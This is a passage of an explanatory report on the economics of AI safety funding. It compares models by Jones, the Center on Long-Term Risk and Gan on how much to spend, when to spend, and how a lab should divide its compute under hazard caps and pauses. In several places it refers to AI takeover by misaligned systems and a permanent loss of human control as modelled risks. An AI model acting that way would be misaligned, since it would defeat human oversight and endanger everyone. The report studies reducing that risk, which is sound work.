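| Developers can't confirm success | Earlier for tests, unclear for other research | Waiting may never give a clear answer, but early results are also harder to trust |
| One failure may be irreversible | Earlier | Results that come after the failure are useless |
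| The horizon is years instead of decades | Earlier for quick projects, neither for slow ones | Savings come soon, but slow projects miss the deadline whenever they start |
| Rivals affect the deadline | Earlier | Each year of delay raises the chance that the method comes too late |
| Knowledge may not transfer to new systems | Later | Researchers can study systems closer to the ones that matter |
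| More capable systems may be harder to align | Earlier, if the results last | The same percentage saving is worth more when the later cost is higher |
| Advances in capability supply research tools | Later for work that agents can do | The same research becomes cheaper |
| Research on future systems has no immediate benefit | Later | It has to earn back its whole cost in the future |
| Alignment adds to a capable system instead of replacing it | Neither | Developers may still have to pay an alignment tax, whenever the research happens |

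## How much should be spent now, and on what schedule?

The comparison with climate policy gives reasons to spend earlier or later, but it doesn't show how much to spend. One model estimates what share of its income a country should spend on lowering the risk of extinction from AI, and another estimates how fast a charitable funder should spend money it has already set aside.

### What a country should pay

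Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't happen, people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person maximises

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV, with c = y − x

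Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings, and β discounts the future. Another dollar spent on safety costs u′(c), the wellbeing the dollar would have bought. It gains −δ′(x)βV, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of the future. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Write s for the share of income spent on safety, and η for the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

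s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c) × c)]

The last factor is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies evaluating safety rules value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

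A simpler calculation uses the same value of life, $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people.

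None of this places any value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

### How effectiveness changes the answer

Jones assumes that if a country spends a share s of its GDP on safety every year for T years, the remaining risk is

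δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of that risk that money can remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

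With these numbers, the best share of GDP to spend in the model is 15.8 percent every year for ten years. When Jones varied one assumption at a time, that share ranged from 5.9 percent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. He then drew the main assumptions at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's conclusion as at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

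These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The mismatch arises because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but counts only one year of lost consumption as the cost.

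The table compares Jones's answers with what his equations give when the cost covers all ten years. The first-column figures for effectiveness of 20, 50 and 80 percent come from his paper, and the rest follow from his equations.

| Removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | Best share of GDP, Jones's version, 1% risk | Ten years of cost, 1% risk | Ten years of cost, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
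| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

In every column, the best budget is zero when spending does too little, then rises as spending becomes more effective, and in two columns it eventually falls again. When spending is very effective, a small budget removes most of the removable risk, so spending more would achieve little. A funder who learns that safety research works better than expected therefore shouldn't always spend more on it.

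With the full cost included and baseline effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best share of GDP to spend is 1 percent at a risk of 2.6 percent and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones found the same 15.8 percent share at a risk of only 1 percent. He cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP therefore still holds for people who accept those estimates and his guess about effectiveness, but not at the 1 percent risk he treats as conservative. Caring about one future generation would raise the best share at that 1 percent risk from zero to about 2.7 percent.

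Smaller budgets can be justified with a simpler calculation. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. If the United States counts only its own 340 million people and values each life at $10 million, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. For $1 billion, the required reduction is about 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline curve implies that $100 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, which is less than required. But that curve spreads the benefits smoothly over trillions of dollars. If researchers tackle the most promising problems first, the first few billion should reduce the risk by much more per dollar than the average.

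### Is a life worth $10 million when everyone might die?

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that these values of life describe what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She tests this against US spending on asteroid detection and deflection. She roughly estimates that the US has spent about $3 billion, and that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million value of a life ten years from now in Jones's model.

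People may spend so little because they care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, in which case the low spending is a mistake and shouldn't guide what a government does. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open. Her point about other countries is harder to answer. A country that pays to reduce a global risk protects everyone, and Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and a country that wants the profits from AI might take more risks once others have made AI safer.

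The effectiveness of spending is a bigger unknown. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put question marks beside the effectiveness parameter in the simple calculation, η = 0.01. That value gives spending of $1,000 a person, while the baseline version of the full model gives nearly $14,000. He also asked whether a planner can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. He suggested that a planner who is unsure of the probabilities should prepare for the worst plausible ones. In the climate model by Barnett and colleagues, doing so can raise research spending considerably, as long as success would remove most of the danger.

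In an online discussion of Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), a commenter objected that people trying to reduce AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it. On Jones's curve, however, more spending always lowers the risk. Suppose a project has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 30 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it would lower the risk by only 40 percent as much as a project that always worked. In the version of the model that counts ten years of cost, that drop in effectiveness would reduce the best share to spend at a 5 percent risk from 8.3 percent to zero.

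### When the danger doesn't pass

Jones treats the risk as a single event that people either survive or don't. Growiec and Prettner let it continue after AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. An AI could have the wrong goals from the start, or it could start with good goals and later fail to correct them as circumstances change. The probability of disaster is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

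where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong and p₄ that good goals can't be corrected later. If every probability is one half, the total is 19 percent. Research that halved p₃ would lower it only to 16 percent, because some of the systems that started with good goals would go wrong later.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner would pay to bring this probability to zero, and conclude that even a low risk justifies large investments in safety. The amount the planner would pay is an upper limit on the budget, but choosing a budget also requires a curve like Jones's that links spending to risk.

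The answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. With the risk aversion that Jones uses, going from 10 to 100 times a subsistence income raises wellbeing by only 10 percent. A planner with these preferences has little to gain from faster growth and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk can't fall to zero. If risk aversion is low enough that the same rise in income doubles wellbeing, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk of extinction, but the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce that risk.

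### A model of when to spend

Jones's planner can spend any dollar on either safety or consumption, so the planner has to decide how much to spend on safety. All the safety spending happens at one steady rate before a known date, so the planner has no choice about timing. By contrast, a charity that has already set money aside for AI risk gains nothing from money left over at the end, so it will spend everything it can usefully spend and only has to decide when.

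The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a model of this decision in 2022. The funder has a stock of money, M, a stock of safety research, R, and a stock of influence over AI developers, I. Each year it spends x_R on research and x_I on influence and invests the rest. The stocks change at these rates:

dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × k(t) + λ_I × I

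The return on invested money is r(t), and λ is negative when a stock loses value over time. The factor k(t) falls as more groups compete to influence developers. The exponents η_R and η_I set how quickly returns diminish within a year. The modellers guessed 0.3 for research. At that value, doubling a year's spending produces only 23 percent more research, while spreading the same money evenly over two years instead of one produces 62 percent more.

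The exponent α_R represents how earlier research changes the amount of new research that the same spending produces. At 0.5, doubling the stock of research makes the same spending produce 41 percent more. This could happen if earlier results split the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. At −0.5, doubling the stock makes the same spending produce 29 percent less, perhaps because only a few hard questions remain and newcomers have more to learn before they can help. The modellers couldn't tell which effect was larger, so they set α_R to zero, with a plausible range from −1.5 to 1. At the ends of that range, doubling the stock would either cut output by 65 percent or double it. They found that spending should be faster at both 0.5 and −0.5 than at zero, and couldn't yet explain the result for −0.5.

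Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / [1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))]

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50 percent chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. In the model's medium case, the chance is 10 percent if AGI arrives immediately. Starting from there, with the model's value of 0.15 for l, another unit of preparedness would add about 1.4 percentage points. At the middle of the curve, it would add 3.8 points.

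The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it maximises the chance of success averaged over the possible dates:

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent a year, accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

For a funder with $100 million to spend over two years, the chance that AGI arrives early can affect the best schedule much more than the return on savings does. If savings earn 8 percent, returns to research diminish as in the model, and each unit of research adds equally to the chance of success, the funder should spend 49 percent of the money in the first year when AGI can't arrive before the end of the second. That share rises to 62 percent if there is a 30 percent chance that AGI arrives right after the first year, and to 72 percent if the chance is 50 percent.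 With no chance of early arrival, raising the return on savings to 20 percent would lower the first-year share only from 49 to 48 percent.

### The schedules it recommended

The modellers solved their equations for three median dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty. The first figure in each table cell is the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in the funder's objective over spending a constant 4 percent a year. The last column contains ranges because the modellers gave slightly different figures in different places.

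| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 6–8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The harder alignment is, the faster a funder should spend if AGI is close, and the slower it should spend if AGI is far away. With decades to go, it can let its money grow until it can afford the level of spending at which each extra dollar helps most, but with eight years to go, it has to spend what it has. For the same reason, a funder with a tenth of the money should save for longer, and one with ten times as much should spend a much larger share each year.

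In most cases, the best schedule was 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest. These are relative gains, so if spending only the interest gave a 20 percent chance of success, the best schedule would give 21 to 23 percent. In the model, good timing helps, but it can't make up for poor projects.

Advance warning helped more, in the form of a "fire alarm" after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. Being able to spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months improved the result by 36 percent, and spending 20 percent in the last year improved it by 56 percent. The possibility of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. It would be unwise to rely on these figures, because a reviewer found that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on the units of money. When the two periods have different exponents, switching from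 dollars to millions of dollars changes the comparison. The modellers accepted the criticism, though their main results assumed no alarm.

### What has changed since 2022

The model's inputs are out of date. The modellers counted $32.3 billion held by sympathetic donors and guessed that about $4 billion of it was for AI. But $17 billion of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt about a month after they took their figures. In the model, the best schedule saves more when the fund is smaller.

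Since then, other donors have committed much larger sums, which favours faster spending. The modellers estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year and called this too low. Charitable spending on AI safety may reach about $1.8 billion in 2026. That would fall within the recommended 5 to 35 percent if funders hold between about $5 billion and $36 billion for AI safety, so they may no longer be spending too slowly.

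AGI also looks closer. Growiec and Prettner report that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. That leaves about six years, less than in the shortest case the modellers tried. The shorter timeline favours spending faster than they recommended for the later dates.

Cheap AI agents, however, are a reason to delay spending. The modellers assumed that progress in AI doesn't affect the price of safety research, so their model leaves out the gain from saving money for work that agents will soon do cheaply. Research could also lose value faster than the 3 percent a year they assumed, which would be another reason to wait, though a weak one over a short period. Even at 12 percent a year, research would keep 70 percent of its value after three years.

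Influence has probably become more expensive as AI companies have grown and governments have become involved. The modellers had assumed that it would eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015. An expected price rise is a reason to buy influence early, but once the price has risen, the money may do more good in research.

### Can anyone trust the schedule?

The model has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. To address this, the modellers drew nearly all of them at random and looked for spending rules that did well across the results. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rule was about 8 percent before then and 6 percent after. Testing the rules this way makes the advice more robust, though the modellers used few samples. It doesn't bring the advice up to date, because the random draws reflect their uncertainty in 2022.

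The best spending rate also depends on what counts as capital. In a second version of the model, the funder draws on skills, people and trust as well as money, and these grow by 40 percent a year at first. The best rate is then 5 to 10 percent a year for a median date of 2030, but at most about 3 percent for 2040 or 2050. The modellers took this version as support for spending faster, but the support is much clearer for short timelines than for long ones.

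The reviewer who found the problem with units also made a more basic objection, that the model treats all funders as one. A real funder controls only part of the money, and others may give less when it gives more. That turns the decision into a game between funders, which is much harder to solve. The modellers replied that people who fund AI safety share a goal and have little effect on what AI companies do. The reviewer thought that the single-funder assumption might be good enough, but that the model's mistakes made its numbers unreliable.

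The assumption that returns diminish at a constant rate is another simplification. Grantmakers need time to find and check projects, so a sudden increase in spending may achieve very little, while a gradual one lets them hire staff and start new organisations. A commenter suggested that the number of useful projects might be limited, or that spending far too freely could damage the field's reputation. The modellers agreed that returns might improve as grantmakers expand. If so, a funder should spend some money early to increase the number of good projects, even if it keeps most of its money for later.

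The modellers thought their biggest mistake was leaving out research that the funder doesn't pay for. The omission hardly matters if other people do little research, but if they do enough to solve the problem without the funder, its schedule makes little difference. AI companies now do a lot of safety research, so a charity's timing matters most for work that the companies would not do, or would do too late.

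## What can be promised when nobody knows how productive safety research is?

Jones and the Center on Long-Term Risk both had to guess how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk. A government that regulates AI needs the same number to know which promises it can keep. Suppose it promises the public that the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe will never exceed some limit, and promises the industry that safety rules will delay AI by at most a year. The government can keep both promises if research is very productive, but will have to break one if research is much less productive than it hoped.

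In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out how productive the research has to be. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also used the model in two other papers to study how a laboratory should divide its computing power and how rival countries could agree to pause. All three are single-author preprints. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output himself.

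### How the model works

In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

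Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, the stock grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/0.05)]

Gan sets σ, the productivity of safety research, at 0.086 a month. At the usual 5 percent safety share, half of the learning comes from watching the laboratory's models in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share.

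The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

[h(F) + k(F) × g] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best system, on a scale from 0 to 1, and g is how fast capability is rising. h(F) is the danger per month of using such a system, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

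*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a year of research at the 5 percent share adds 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to S. This multiplies the hazard of every later system by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. If the laboratory quadruples the safety share to 20 percent, it learns 1.5 times as fast, so a year adds 1.55 and multiplies later hazard by 0.21. Four times the computing power therefore removes only another 40 percent of the remaining hazard.

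In this model, slowing down adds some hazard as well as reducing it. Suppose a system in use carries a hazard of 0.02 a month and the next advance adds 0.10, however long it takes. The total hazard is then 0.16 if the advance takes three months and 0.22 if it takes six. But three more months of research at the usual share also cut all later hazard by 23 percent. If that later hazard would otherwise total 1, slowing down adds 0.06 and removes 0.23.

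### A productivity that nobody has measured

The value of σ comes from two judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures. In its worked example, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this second case as a 12-month pause at the start, which he says is his own assumption. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and computing power stops growing. He then finds the σ at which the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and calls it the fitted productivity.

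A change of ten percentage points in the second judgement would change σ, the productivity of safety research, by about a third. According to Gan's paper on dividing computing power, σ would be 0.060 if the safety rules reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and 0.117 if they reduced it to 30 percent.

### Why two promises need a minimum productivity

Gan's first promise caps the combined hazard from the three leading companies at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. The cap is not very strict, since it allows almost a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every month. The second promise is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from AI Futures' estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

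Without any knowledge from this period, the most capable system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1, and at this rate a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This hazard is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap.

If the laboratory gave all its computing power to safety, it would use 20 times as much as usual but learn only 2.74 times as fast. At the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay. Gan's two promises might therefore both hold only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. At half the fitted value, the task would take 34 months even if the laboratory did only safety research.

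Many people would consider 75 percent far too high an estimate of the risk. Like Jones, Gan cites AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and he adds a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The model gives the same minimum of 0.57 at 25, 10 and 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion to the risk. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the cap stayed at 0.049, the formula would give a minimum of about 0.21. The minimum depends on how strict the cap is relative to the full-speed risk, so research that is productive enough to support a loose promise might not support a strict one.

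If extra research in the next few years, before this period begins, halved the hazard of every later system, then by the same formula the laboratory would need 14.2 months of learning instead of 17.2, and the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. Early research helps only if its results still apply to the later systems.

### Learning first, then resuming development

A laboratory also has to build the more capable systems, so it can't devote everything to safety for 30 months. Gan proposes a schedule that comes close. For the first 12 months, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. It then follows its original development plan exactly a year late.

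The laboratory's computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety. This schedule keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because 0.57 is based only on the danger of using the final system. The last step towards that system is equally dangerous, so the laboratory has to halve the hazard once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any schedule would work.

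At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity. The schedule looks even better when both options are compared at the same productivity. By the model's equations, full speed at 0.69 would carry a risk of about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, learning first would leave a risk of 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

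It leaves customers without AI services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The percentage is low because services grow so quickly in the model that the first two years account for only 7 percent of the five-year total. The laboratory would also have to keep doubling its computing power every six months with nothing to sell. The model leaves out revenue, so it doesn't show who would pay for this.

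Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the services customers lose to the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the laboratory could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but still about half in the first two years. The risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because the laboratory would no longer be preparing for lower productivity.

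The two promises guarantee much less than these risk figures suggest. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a laboratory could keep both promises and still be about as dangerous as one working at full speed. The schedule's overall risk is lower because its hazard stays far below the cap until near the end. A government that wants to promise a low overall risk would have to limit the total hazard over the period as well as the monthly rate.

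This model also leaves out the rival country. In the paper on agreements, Gan adds a rival that starts six months behind and doesn't slow down. In that case, a monthly cap on the leader's hazard lowers the leader's own risk but raises the risk to the world, because the rival can catch up while both have very capable systems.

### If the knowledge does not transfer

So far, knowledge gained on the first system is assumed to protect people equally well from every later one. If half of that knowledge instead becomes useless by the end of the period, a year of research at the usual share still multiplies hazard by 0.36 at first, but by the end it multiplies hazard by 0.60, a smaller reduction.

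Learning first then needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, so it fails even if research is as productive as Gan assumes. Another schedule might still work, because the minimum for any schedule is about 0.49 times the fitted value. But Gan doesn't provide a schedule that does, and the gap between 0.49 and 1.07 is too wide to say much about what a government could promise.

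Poor transfer can also make it better to pause later. In the table, the laboratory instead stops capability research for 12 months, moves that computing power to safety, and then resumes capability research with safety back at its usual share. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
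|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half the knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk. Starting the pause at once instead of in the best month adds at most three percentage points, so on these numbers a government that doesn't know the best month adds little risk by starting immediately. Starting too late can add more. In the last row, waiting until month 13.5 would leave a 32 percent risk, and pausing very close to the end would be worse than not pausing at all.

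A late pause may also start after the laboratory has exceeded the hazard cap. In the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below 0.049 a month. With a looser cap of 0.15, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because too little of the knowledge from an earlier pause would last until the end, and the hazard would already have passed the cap before a later one.

### Waiting to become safer and waiting to find out

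Gan's rule for when a pause helps builds on earlier work, including Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Both compare the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting. In Gan's version, a month's pause saves

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of the system already in use. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 16 it is negative, because the system in use has become dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

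In Bostrom's model with several phases, a later pause can be worth more. The last row of the table is an example, since more capable systems make safety research more productive. According to Gan, Bostrom also warns that computing power could pile up during a pause and make progress dangerously fast afterwards.

In Gan's model, this faster progress can lower the risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The laboratory waits while its system is fairly harmless, then uses its extra computing power to spend less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The result assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If rushing makes it more dangerous, for example because researchers have less time to notice problems, Bostrom's worry could be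 right even for an early pause.

Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo consider a different reason for going slowly in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, people learn how dangerous a technology is both by using it and by waiting. The regulator doesn't know how this learning works, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. As in the earlier distinction between research that changes the odds and research that reveals them, a month of waiting makes later systems safer in Gan's model, while in theirs it helps people judge how safe the technology already is.

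Gan's regulator chooses a rule without knowing how productive the research is and never finds out. Nobody has a way to measure hazard, but if a real regulator had one, it might see during the first few months of a pause whether safety research was reducing the hazard, and could then extend or shorten the pause.

### Promising dates instead of safety

A government could avoid having to measure hazard by fixing how a laboratory divides its computing power. Gan considers a rule that gives 7.7 percent to capability research, 25 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Each level of capability would then arrive on a known date, up to 12 months late, however productive the safety research is, but the risk would still depend on that productivity.

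With a cap on hazard, the delay depends on the productivity of safety research instead. In the table, the laboratory develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay below it. Gan adjusts the danger so that developing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row.

| Productivity (fitted value = 1) | Delay under the cap | Change in risk under the cap | Change in risk with fixed shares |
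|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 11 points lower | 59 points lower |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 7 points higher | 35 points lower |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 20 points higher | 15 points lower |
| 0 | Development never finishes | – | 5 points higher |

The cap does badly here partly because of how the laboratory obeys it. The hazard doesn't reach the limit until month 13, so the laboratory does nothing extra for more than a year, then spends a long time just below the limit with a dangerous system in use. A laboratory that did safety research first would obey the same cap with far less risk, if the research was productive enough.

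The table also depends on the adjustment to 75 percent. If the systems are equally dangerous in every case and only the research is less productive, then at half the fitted productivity the risk at full speed is 93.5 percent, and the cap lowers the risk to 88 percent instead of raising it. The delay is then 33 months, so the government still breaks its promise about dates.

With these numbers, fixed shares are safer unless safety research achieves almost nothing, in which case moving slowly only means spending more time with dangerous systems. A government that fixed the shares would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges can be difficult.

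### Why safety work should come early

In the paper on dividing computing power, Gan replaces the cap on hazard with a limit on the services customers give up. The regulator then seeks the lowest risk possible within that limit. The main limit is 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received in the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The rules in the table take computing power only from customers, so they cause no delay.

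| Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount of value under each of the last three rules. Moving the safety work to the start lowers the risk by another seven points, because knowledge gained early protects people from more of the later systems and because computing power is less valuable to customers early on, when the models are weaker.

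During the first year, the smaller loss to customers from doing research earlier matters much more than the extra protection. Most of the danger comes at the end, so about 88 percent of it is still ahead at month 12, and knowledge gained then protects almost as much as knowledge gained at the start. Over the same 12 months, the value to customers of a given share of computing power nearly triples.

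The case for early work depends on how Gan models learning. In the main version, a laboratory that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research learns as much per month at the start as it does 18 months later, when its total computing power is eight times as large. If learning depended on the amount of computing power rather than the share, later safety work would be more productive. Gan shows that the growth in computing power might then favour neither early nor late work. Rising productivity could also reverse the advice to work early, but in the main version productivity would have to more than triple over the period.

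The advice still holds if the estimated danger is lower. If going at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, following the last rule in the table reduces it to 14 percent.

Taking some of the computing power from capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more point. It would help more if the limit on what customers give up were larger, or if the laboratory already did a great deal of capability research. In the model, slowing capability research requires the smaller sacrifice once that research uses more than 64 percent of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

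### Choosing a rule before the productivity is known

A regulator may have to fix the shares years before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much harm this ignorance does by considering 13 scenarios. The research might be more or less productive, lose value as AI advances, benefit from growing computing power, or speed up capability research. The danger might also continue after the period ends.

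For each limit on what customers give up, Gan looks for one set of constant shares that never does much worse than the best choice for whichever case is true. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't speed up capability research, the chosen shares are within 0.3 percentage points of the best. A less productive research programme lowers the benefit of every rule but hardly changes which one is best. It also doesn't change how much customers give up under a rule or how long the rule delays development, so the regulator knows in advance which rules it can accept.

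A regulator's ignorance does more harm when safety research also makes AI more capable. A given rule then delays development less and harms customers less, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety research. Under the main limit, the chosen shares can be 5.9 points worse than the best ones if customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end. The regulator could remove this loss by finding out whether safety research has this side effect, but learning whether the research's productivity is low would not reduce it.

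Productivity therefore matters a great deal to a government that promises a level of safety, but very little to one that only wants to spend a fixed budget well. Charities and public research funds usually just want to spend a fixed budget well, so they can choose between early and late safety work without first working out how productive it is. Gan's test supports this only for constant shares and a budget whose size is already decided. How much to spend still depends on productivity, as it did in Jones's model.

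A rule can be close to the best available and still leave people in great danger. If the danger continues after the most capable system arrives, then under the main limit the chosen shares leave a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. Knowing in advance how productive safety research is would have lowered that chance by at most 0.15 percentage points, because none of the affordable rules in the comparison does much better.
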